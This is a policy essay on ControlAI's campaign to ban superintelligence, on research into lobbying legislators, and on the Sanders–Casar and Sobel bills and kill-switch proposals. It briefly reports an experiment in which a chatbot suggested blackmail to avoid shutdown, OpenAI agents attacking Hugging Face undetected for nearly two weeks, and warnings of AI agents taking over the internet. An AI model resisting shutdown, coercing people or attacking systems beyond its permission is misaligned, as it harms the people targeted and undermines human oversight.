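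Legislators also had more time to sign before the later count. A legislator briefed in early May 2025 had days to sign before García Martínez stopped counting, but a year before the next count. By then, legislators could also see that many colleagues had signed, which makes signing safer.

Neither rate shows that the briefings caused anyone to sign. Legislators who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the email. Some signed by email or before the meeting had properly started, so at least a few needed no briefing. Measuring the effect of the briefings would require knowing how many of the same legislators would have signed if ControlAI had simply asked.

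lgonza and their co-author compare the speed of ControlAI's campaign with that of eight others in Britain and rank it at or near the top. They disclose that they belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Their ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI signed up roughly 47 in 16 months. Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years for its campaign for a climate law, although signing the parliamentary motion it used commits an MP to little.

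ControlAI still did well for a group with about three advisers in Britain, no contacts in Parliament at the start and a subject few members knew. It has had far less access to ministers, who largely decide which bills become law. According to the same assessment, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

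### Experiments on legislators

Researchers have run experiments on legislators, though none of those described here tested a warning about extinction. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received one of six versions. The email told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank that sent it, and it presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then counted clicks on links, as well as registrations for and attendance at a webinar for legislators.

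Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of legislators had responded to the plain description, a story would have raised that to 6.7%. The ethical version did as well as the one about competition. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in their summary for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party and that legislators in states without AI laws engaged more.

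An advocate can infer from this that legislators are about as willing to read a story as a fact sheet, even on a technical subject. But it is little help in predicting what legislators will do next, since they can attend a webinar and then oppose every bill discussed there. The researchers also sent their emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Getting a legislator's attention may not lead to action. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial of emails to state legislators about harmful childhood experiences. Adding economic data to figures for the legislator's own state raised the share who viewed the first email by 42.6%, but it didn't change how many clicked through to the policy brief or asked for a consultation.

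*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a series of experiments that come closer to what ControlAI does, using real lobbyists in two American states. In the first experiment, an advocate for veterans met legislators in their offices and explained bills the researchers had picked at random. A staffer of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. The researchers then checked which legislators co-sponsored each bill.

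The advocate met with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but his briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators information, in one case also sending it by post, and asked for a supportive tweet. These messages didn't work either. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outsider who wants something.

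This result is a strong reason for caution about crediting ControlAI's signatures to its briefings. The veterans' advocate was well connected and met people face to face, yet he changed nothing that the researchers could measure. But his bills were already drafted and dealt with familiar questions. Camp and colleagues note that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators are deciding what to work on. Most British parliamentarians had not formed a view on superintelligence when ControlAI approached them, so there was more room to influence them. The result also suggests that campaigners should spend more time on parliamentary researchers and committee staff, whose advice members may trust more than that of campaigners.

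### Opinions that move without a briefing

Officials can change their minds about AI in large numbers without meeting any campaigner. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues think it a likely cause, though they can't rule out others.

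If a group had briefed all these officials in early 2023 and compared their answers before and after, it would have seen an 18-point gain, most or all of which would have happened without the briefings. ControlAI's British campaign took place during a similarly eventful period.

Among the officials, 54% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which supports García Martínez's impression that legislators want to learn. But 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any such decisions in the next few years. Officials who feel uninformed about AI but don't expect to deal with it may listen politely to advocates and then do little to help them.

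Support can also become partisan, although early American lawmaking on AI looked bipartisan. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff studied how this happens to new issues such as AI by surveying 129 state legislators in 44 states and examining debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. A campaign should therefore report its supporters by party as well as in total, because a rising total could hide falling support in one party.

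### Emails, videos and protests

ControlAI also helps citizens write to their representatives. British subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and their co-author credit with about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. But each email costs the group almost nothing, and some may have persuaded a legislator to accept a meeting. In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages from constituents but reports no result from them.

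Experiments suggest that contact from constituents can influence legislators. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, which raised the chance that a legislator voted for it by about 12 percentage points. Camp and colleagues cite another study, in which phone calls from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators but calls from constituents seemed to have some. Bullying is an easier subject to lobby on than superintelligence, because legislators already know what it is and few lobbyists defend it.

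Many messages to legislators go unread. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five emails about science that researchers sent to about 3,000 state legislators in 2020, 46% of whom opened none of them. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four trials in which the tactics that helped most often were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committees. Legislators may also come to trust such messages less. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that Cornell researchers sent every state legislator in the country letters from supposed constituents, some of them written by AI, and that legislators couldn't tell which were which. Phone calls and visits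 from constituents are harder to fake, at least for now.

ControlAI gets far more views by paying online creators than by posting its own YouTube videos. Its own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. SciShow's host, Hank Green, took the sponsorship but told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

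Creators also have a reason to choose the most alarming version of a story. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in Anthropic's paper, and then it drew 10 million views. Legislators may hear from more constituents because of such a video, but those constituents will be worried about something more lurid than the paper's main finding.

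The effect of such videos on policy is hard to measure because they reach every constituency at once and leave no comparison group. A campaign could at least find out how many viewers act by giving them a link for contacting their representative and counting how many use it.

Protests on other issues have influenced legislators. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, more or less by chance. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger, Republicans won more votes the next year, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party could threaten a member's seat, whereas San Francisco's representatives had little to fear from the small crowd outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Protests about AI may do more by attracting journalists,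 whose articles advisers then bring to briefings.

### A test that would settle more

ControlAI could find out what its briefings add by drawing lots. Suppose 20% of MPs would sign if the group simply asked, and a briefing raises this to 30%. A common standard for such a test is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of legislators needed in each group is:

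n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.3, and their average, p̄, is 0.25. The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The squared bracket is about 2.93, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 294 MPs per group after rounding up. The two groups together need 588 of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons.

Even this assumes that every MP in the first group accepts the briefing. If only half do, that group's rate rises to just 25%, and each group needs about 1,100 legislators. The total of about 2,200 is more than both houses of Parliament have combined.

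A staggered design is much more practical, because it draws lots only among legislators who have already agreed to meet:

1. ControlAI emails all of them the statement and asks them to sign.
2. It draws lots to decide who gets a briefing this month and who gets one in two months.
3. Just before the second group's briefings, it compares how many in each group have signed.

Every legislator in the test eventually gets a briefing. ControlAI's own figures imply an effect large enough for a small test to detect. If the email alone persuades 5% and a briefing raises this to 33%, the sample-size formula gives 30 legislators per group, or perhaps 40 because the formula is less accurate for small groups. ControlAI held about ten meetings a month in Britain, so it could have recruited 80 legislators in eight months.

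The result would apply only to legislators willing to meet. Those still waiting for a briefing might hear the argument from colleagues, which would make the briefing's effect look smaller than it is. Once they have been briefed too, no unbriefed group will be left for comparison, so nobody can measure whether the effect lasts.

Another design compares each legislator's support for bills she was briefed on with her support for bills she wasn't. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer, one of Camp's co-authors, describes preparing briefings on 16 bills and giving each of about 75 legislators four of them at random. That produces about 1,200 legislator-bill pairs, about 300 of them with a briefing, from a fairly small chamber. A campaign could do this with separate AI measures, such as incident reporting, licensing and whistleblower protection. The design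 would work badly for testing the extinction argument itself, because a legislator who comes to fear superintelligence during a briefing on licensing may also support measures she wasn't briefed on.

Campaigners could also have coders read legislators' speeches without knowing which members have been briefed. The coders would record whether each speech mentions extinction or loss of control, describes the risk accurately and asks for anything specific. If mentions rise from 1 to 5 per 100 speeches among briefed members and from 1 to 3 among the rest, the estimated effect of the briefings is 2 extra mentions per 100 speeches. This assumes that mentions would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the briefings, which is doubtful if members choose whether to attend but reasonable if the order of briefings is random.

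Researchers have done similar work on a larger scale. *Bottom Up?* describes a study that used machine learning to classify more than 122 million tweets and trace whose concerns state legislators take up. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), legislators respond to both national politicians and people in their own state, above all to politically engaged partisans. Scott (2023) ran a randomised trial of emails connecting researchers with state legislators and reports that the emails increased legislators' use of research evidence. A similar trial could test whether legislators use what they learn about AI from briefings.

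No experiment can show that a campaign caused a particular law, because that law passes or fails only once. Documents are better evidence. Mondaq reports that ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, which is enough to establish that the group influenced its wording. Showing that the group influenced a minister would take similar evidence, such as official advice that cites a briefing, or a former official's statement that a briefing changed the government's position.

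## Matching the request to the warning

Campaigners often argue in a single sentence that superintelligence should be banned because AI could kill everyone. A legislator can accept the warning and still doubt that a ban would make anyone safer. Each common frame suggests a remedy, but the remedy works only if a further assumption holds.

| Frame | Remedy it suggests | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
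| AI could kill everyone | Prohibit superintelligence | Officials can recognise dangerous work early, and other countries also stop |
| AI is improving faster than people can check it | Slow down by agreement | Developers use the extra time well, and outsiders can detect cheating |
| Only the companies know what they are building | Audits and incident reports | Auditors can find the danger, and somebody has the power to act on it |
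| China could get there first | Build faster | The winner can control what it builds |

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI accepts that a ban in one country would not be enough. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection is strongest if China is close behind. President Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and if he is right, the country could pause for a while without losing its lead.

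A slowdown has the same difficulty. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours trying to slow down if other countries do. Both may be sincere, but their conditions mean that neither has to go first. Those conditions also require verification. Inspectors could probably find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but they would struggle to detect a better algorithm.

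Audits and incident reports follow more easily from their premise, because a country can require them without anyone else's consent. But they don't stop anything by themselves. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous and no official can order the company to change it, the public will know about the danger but still be just as exposed to it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. It has five main parts:

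- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund artificial superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction or improving themselves.
- **A temporary pause.** Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune AI systems above a computing threshold, or release finished ones, until a new department had its staff and its safety rules.
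- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** Companies would submit plans to it before development and need its approval before release.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could dissolve a company and seize its assets. Employees who break the rules without having made the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry.
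- **A foreign policy.** The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which the department's head would adjust every year. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. For a company with 10,000 of them, the threshold is:

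10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is far below superintelligence. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above it. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does the same. A campaigner who tells a legislator that the Sanders–Casar bill only bans machines nobody has built leaves out the pause, which would affect most leading AI companies immediately.

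Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in three years. Adjusting the threshold every year can solve this if the person who adjusts it wants to keep it useful.

The president would appoint the secretary. Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. A president with his views could appoint a secretary who quickly writes weak rules and ends the pause. Refusing to staff the department would instead prolong the pause indefinitely. The bill's supporters should be able to explain how the law would work under a president who dislikes it.

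The pause on modification could also do harm, because developers often fix a dangerous flaw in a model by training it further. The ban on fine-tuning that The Standard describes would prevent this unless the law made an exception. However, the duty to submit plans before development would let officials object before testing, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

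### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, uses the same definition as the bill he introduced, although other provisions may have changed. The draft bans superintelligence and then regulates three kinds of "precursor" to it:

1. *Resources*, above all computing power. The government could make large suppliers record who uses their chips, how much and for what.
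2. *Skills*, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when an AI system can do these without meaningful human direction.
3. *Accelerants*, meaning research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The draft names automated AI research, but exempts work in which a person approves each important stage in advance.

A person who intentionally or recklessly helps develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would order the model destroyed. If an AI system's abilities approached a level that threatened national security, ministers could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

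The draft covers more than its title suggests. It treats work designed to improve an AI's ability to hack independently as helping to develop superintelligence, and it allows no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. A British firm that trains an AI to break into banks' systems so that the banks can repair them could therefore commit an offence that carries a life sentence. The draft also binds the Crown, so it would restrict the government's own intelligence agencies. Ministers who support a ban on rogue AI may object to giving up tools they expect hostile states to build.

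ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* doesn't cover work carried out wholly abroad. A company whose researchers do a substantial part of a project's technical work in London could not escape the ban by moving only its computers to Texas, but it could by moving the researchers too. The draft presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, which is a fair description of what such a law could achieve. It would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty with inspections and to hold ministerial meetings on the subject twice a year, but it could not oblige other countries to sign.

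Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

### Kill switches

Sobel had earlier asked for less. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes his proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, supported by more than ten MPs from several parties, would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a power can work only with international agreement. That seems too strong, since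 a minister could stop an attack launched from a British data centre without other countries' agreement. But the minister couldn't shut down a copy of the model running in another country.

In the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed a "kill switch" bill. Such a measure appeals to legislators who reject a pause, because companies can keep developing AI until there is an emergency. But it works only if somebody notices the problem, accepts the consequences of a shutdown and gives the order before the system has copied itself elsewhere. A switch would have been no use during the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover its agents' breach, a delay reported in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

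### Disclosure laws and a voluntary accord

California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws based on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily pay.

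These laws do not follow from a belief that superintelligence will kill everyone, because a company could comply fully, publish an honest account of the danger and keep building. But the laws exist, and legislators can support them without deciding whether AI will cause human extinction.

The federal government relies on voluntary measures. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that no court can enforce. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI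 and Anthropic had already promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says none took meaningful steps to back up those promises.

| Measure | Approach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban, pause and federal approval | In committee in both chambers after the November elections |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Kill switch | A proposal, not a law |
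| Sobel's bill | Ban and control of precursors | Second reading was set for 13 November; the government opposes it |
| Sobel's amendment | Emergency shutdown of data centres | The government has rejected the idea |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' law | Disclosure and audits | Passed |
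| White House accord | Company controls and outside auditors | Signed, but voluntary |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What counts as superintelligence

Even the sponsors of the American bill changed their definition within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This arguably covered chatbots already on sale. By 23 September, the AI had to exceed humans across most domains, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release.

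| Who uses the word | What it means | What it would include |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A harmless system that is better than people at most things, or a narrow one that can design a deadly plague |
| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | A weapon that a hostile state controls perfectly |
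| Sobel's amendment | AI that can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability on its own | Only systems that can do all three |
| President Trump | Any AI | An ordinary chatbot |

Nobody can safely test whether a machine could disempower humanity or defeat the British army, and a prosecutor who waited for proof would probably be too late. Both bills therefore rely on precursors, which people can test for in existing systems. But this means the ban would apply much sooner. If the American precursor rule covers any system able to do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, it may already apply to some of the best models. The sponsors might welcome that, but they should say so, because "ban superintelligence" sounds like a law about future systems.

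Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" in government documents causes a different problem. He said that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and according to Common Dreams, he apparently didn't know that "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. The order wouldn't change how a court interpreted the word in the Sanders–Casar bill, which has its own definition, but it could change how voters and officials understand it. Someone who has learned from the White House that superintelligence is the new name for AI may think that campaigners want to ban ChatGPT.

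The new usage also lets politicians appear to have dealt with the problem. The White House accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, so a senator who supports it can tell worried constituents that he has acted on superintelligence, even though the accord doesn't prohibit any system. Poll results could also be misleading, because people who support "rules for superintelligence" may have chatbots in mind. Campaigners can't easily give up a word that is in their bills and slogans, but they can define it whenever they use it, for instance as "AI that could overpower governments". That phrase also fits both bills better than a comparison with human intelligence does.

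### The national-security frame

British campaigners have gone furthest in presenting superintelligence as a security threat, and ControlAI's statement for legislators describes it that way. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the group's campaign to have the threat formally recognised, according to Fortune (2026). Sobel wants the government to make it a security priority and to raise it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

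The frame is popular across parties partly because politicians can support it for different reasons. A conservative who distrusts business regulation may accept it for the sake of defence, and a socialist may welcome any limit on technology companies. Neither has to tell constituents that AI could kill everyone. Governments can also take security threats seriously without knowing how likely they are. In November 2025, a British minister told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possible development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

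The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once AI becomes a security matter, governments are more willing to impose restrictions that hurt the economy and less satisfied with voluntary promises. Companies used to dealing with technology ministries end up dealing with defence officials. ControlAI's draft follows this logic by giving its powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing and domestic security.

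But defence officials are also responsible for ensuring their country has the better weapons. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Campaigners who describe superintelligence as powerful enough to defeat any army partly agree with him, but disagree about whether the winner could control it.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose one country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back. With probability *q*, nobody can control the system and both countries suffer a loss *L*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the rival loses the same amount. If the rival has stopped, building is worth the risk only when:

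(1 − q) × W > q × L

If catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, the builder should go ahead only if *q*, the risk of catastrophe, is below one in eleven, or about 9%. A government that thinks the risk is higher will want both countries to stop.

That changes if the rival is building anyway. A country that stops alone still faces the risk of catastrophe and may also lose the race. Suppose a single builder brings a 20% risk and two racers are equally likely to win. By the same figures, stopping alone would be the better choice only if the race raised the risk above 28%, perhaps by making both sides careless. So even a frightened government may keep racing unless it can verify that its rival has stopped.

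The numbers are invented, but the model shows why an advocate using the security frame has to add that no country could control superintelligence. That claim makes victory look less likely and so encourages an agreement. A briefing that describes superintelligence only as a decisive weapon makes victory look more valuable, and could persuade a legislator to support a race instead.

Some officials are trying to combine security with restraint. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Other measures suit both camps. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin supports stronger controls on chip exports because they could give the United States more leverage in treaty talks. People who want to win the AI race would support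 the same controls to keep China behind, and China can't be sure which purpose they serve.

### A ban now or smaller steps first

One argument for smaller steps is that a ban on superintelligence currently has little chance of winning enough votes to override a veto from Trump. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. Even if they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 House Republicans.

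Wiblin thinks Congress could take other steps straight away. It could require companies to protect their models from Chinese theft and report incidents, and it could protect whistleblowers. He sees some signs that large majorities would support kill switches too. Congress could also add funding for federal AI oversight to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. Senators could block unsuitable nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath about the models they are training and their unpublished safety tests.

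These measures would be useful even if the extinction argument turned out to be wrong, so legislators don't have to settle that argument before adopting them. They would also build the expertise a government needs to ban training runs, including experience inspecting them.

The best argument for asking for a ban at once is that superintelligence could still arrive even if every smaller step succeeded. Incident reports record what has already gone wrong, so they would be no use after an incident that killed everyone. An advocate who says AI may end humanity and then asks only for incident reporting also sounds as though she doesn't believe her own warning. If advocates ask only for what can pass now, legislators may conclude that the danger requires nothing more.

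Supporters of a ban can point out that a bill may matter without passing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that even if Sanders' efforts fail, they show he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. The British government refused a ban but said it was exploring something narrower, as one would expect if a large request made a smaller one look reasonable. But ministers had called the subject serious ten months earlier, and the July incidents would have put pressure on them anyway.

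Wiblin doesn't think the smaller steps will be enough. He expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, would persuade Trump or produce enough votes to override him. He thinks the slogan would then be "ban superintelligence", and he wants people to draft that legislation now, while they have time to think. His disagreement with Miotti is largely about timing, because Miotti's group wants legislators to commit to a prohibition before the next disaster, in the hope of preventing it.

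A campaign can ask for both, as ControlAI did with Sobel's amendment and then his bill. The two requests conflict when a legislator has time for only one AI measure, or when companies offer to accept disclosure rules if Congress drops everything stricter. Advocates who expect such an offer should decide beforehand which smaller measures a ban would also require. A register of who uses large amounts of computing power is an obvious one, because officials can't stop a training run they don't know about.

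## When alarm drives policy

Rob Wiblin expects strict AI rules to pass only after another shock, and laws written after shocks have a poor reputation. Policy is alarm-driven when a surge of fear shapes its timing or content more than evidence about the risk and the remedy does. Such a law may still turn out well, since frightened people are sometimes right. But nobody has checked it as carefully as they should, and it may last for decades.

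### How fear can distort a law

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one way this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which people find a danger more believable because they keep hearing about it:

1. A striking event or claim makes a danger easy to recall.
2. People who know little about it treat other people's concern as evidence, and repeat the warning.
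3. Doubters keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant.
4. Journalists and politicians respond to what looks like a consensus, so everyone hears about the danger even more.

A thousand people may therefore be voicing concern based on one piece of evidence. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can also overcome apathy about a real danger. Silence can spread the same way, when worried people say nothing because nobody important seems to share their concern.

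Sunstein later gave the name "probability neglect" to the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, they offered more, but far less than ten times as much. Voters who think this way give politicians credit for acting on a frightening outcome, but very little for checking how likely it is. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney almost made this neglect a rule. His "1 percent doctrine", as Sanger and Volz recall it, held that the government had to act on even a remote risk if the consequences were terrible enough.

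In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about the problem long before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that the country can fix the problem if it tries. Next they discover what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest fades and another issue takes over, but the agencies and programmes founded during the excitement usually survive. A legislator who accepts this account has a reason to pass something before the public loses interest, and an equally good reason to worry about what it contains, since any agency or programme it creates will probably last.

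### Love Canal and the asteroid survey

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Residents found waste seeping into their basements, and President Carter declared an emergency in 1978. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that 11 of 36 residents it had tested had damaged chromosomes. The study had no proper comparison group, and a later study with one found no excess damage. But within days of the announcement, Carter declared a second emergency and offered to move hundreds more families. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites across the country.

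The law is still in force, but alarm was a poor guide to which sites deserved money, and a lot of it was spent badly. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi examined 150 Superfund sites in the 1990s and found that at most of them, preventing one case of cancer cost more than $100 million. That doesn't make the whole programme a mistake, because the waste was dangerous and cleaning it up had benefits besides preventing cancer. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) found that cleanups reduced birth defects among babies born nearby by roughly 20–25%.

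Warnings about asteroids led to a better result. In 1994 astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as large as the Earth. In March 1998 they announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, but ruled this out the next day. Two months later, NASA promised Congress that within ten years it would find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 2011, slightly late, it reported that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%. None was known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

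The asteroid campaigners also warned of the end of civilisation, but they asked for something cheap whose success anyone could measure. It also helped that physicists could calculate an asteroid's path, no company made money from asteroids, and no rival country gained if America looked for them. Advocates of AI rules can also make a measurable request, but they face far more opposition.

### From a resignation to the Senate floor

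Jacob Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed him later that week. Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Coxon's post eventually drew more than 150 million views. According to The Indian Express, two more safety researchers, formerly of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gave NBC similar warnings.

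This looked partly like a cascade, because the posts mostly added more opinions rather than evidence. But the insiders had formed their fears at work, not from Coxon, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had given outsiders evidence of their own. Still, people in this small field read the same arguments and often work for the same few employers, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be.

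Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Representative Greg Landsman said the national debt would take decades to fix, but said of AI, "This is so straightforward." His confidence resembles the optimism that Downs described in the early response to an alarming problem. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsors a bill on AI kill switches, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

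A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who brings such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The member supported a select committee because their own staff would then not have to learn the subject. Many colleagues reacted the other way, but this member's reaction shows that a warning can draw attention to an issue while alienating a particular listener.

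President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction and that he worried about failing to "win AI". Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. That would be March 2027, so legislators will soon have an early date to judge him by, although "as little as" also allows for a later one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

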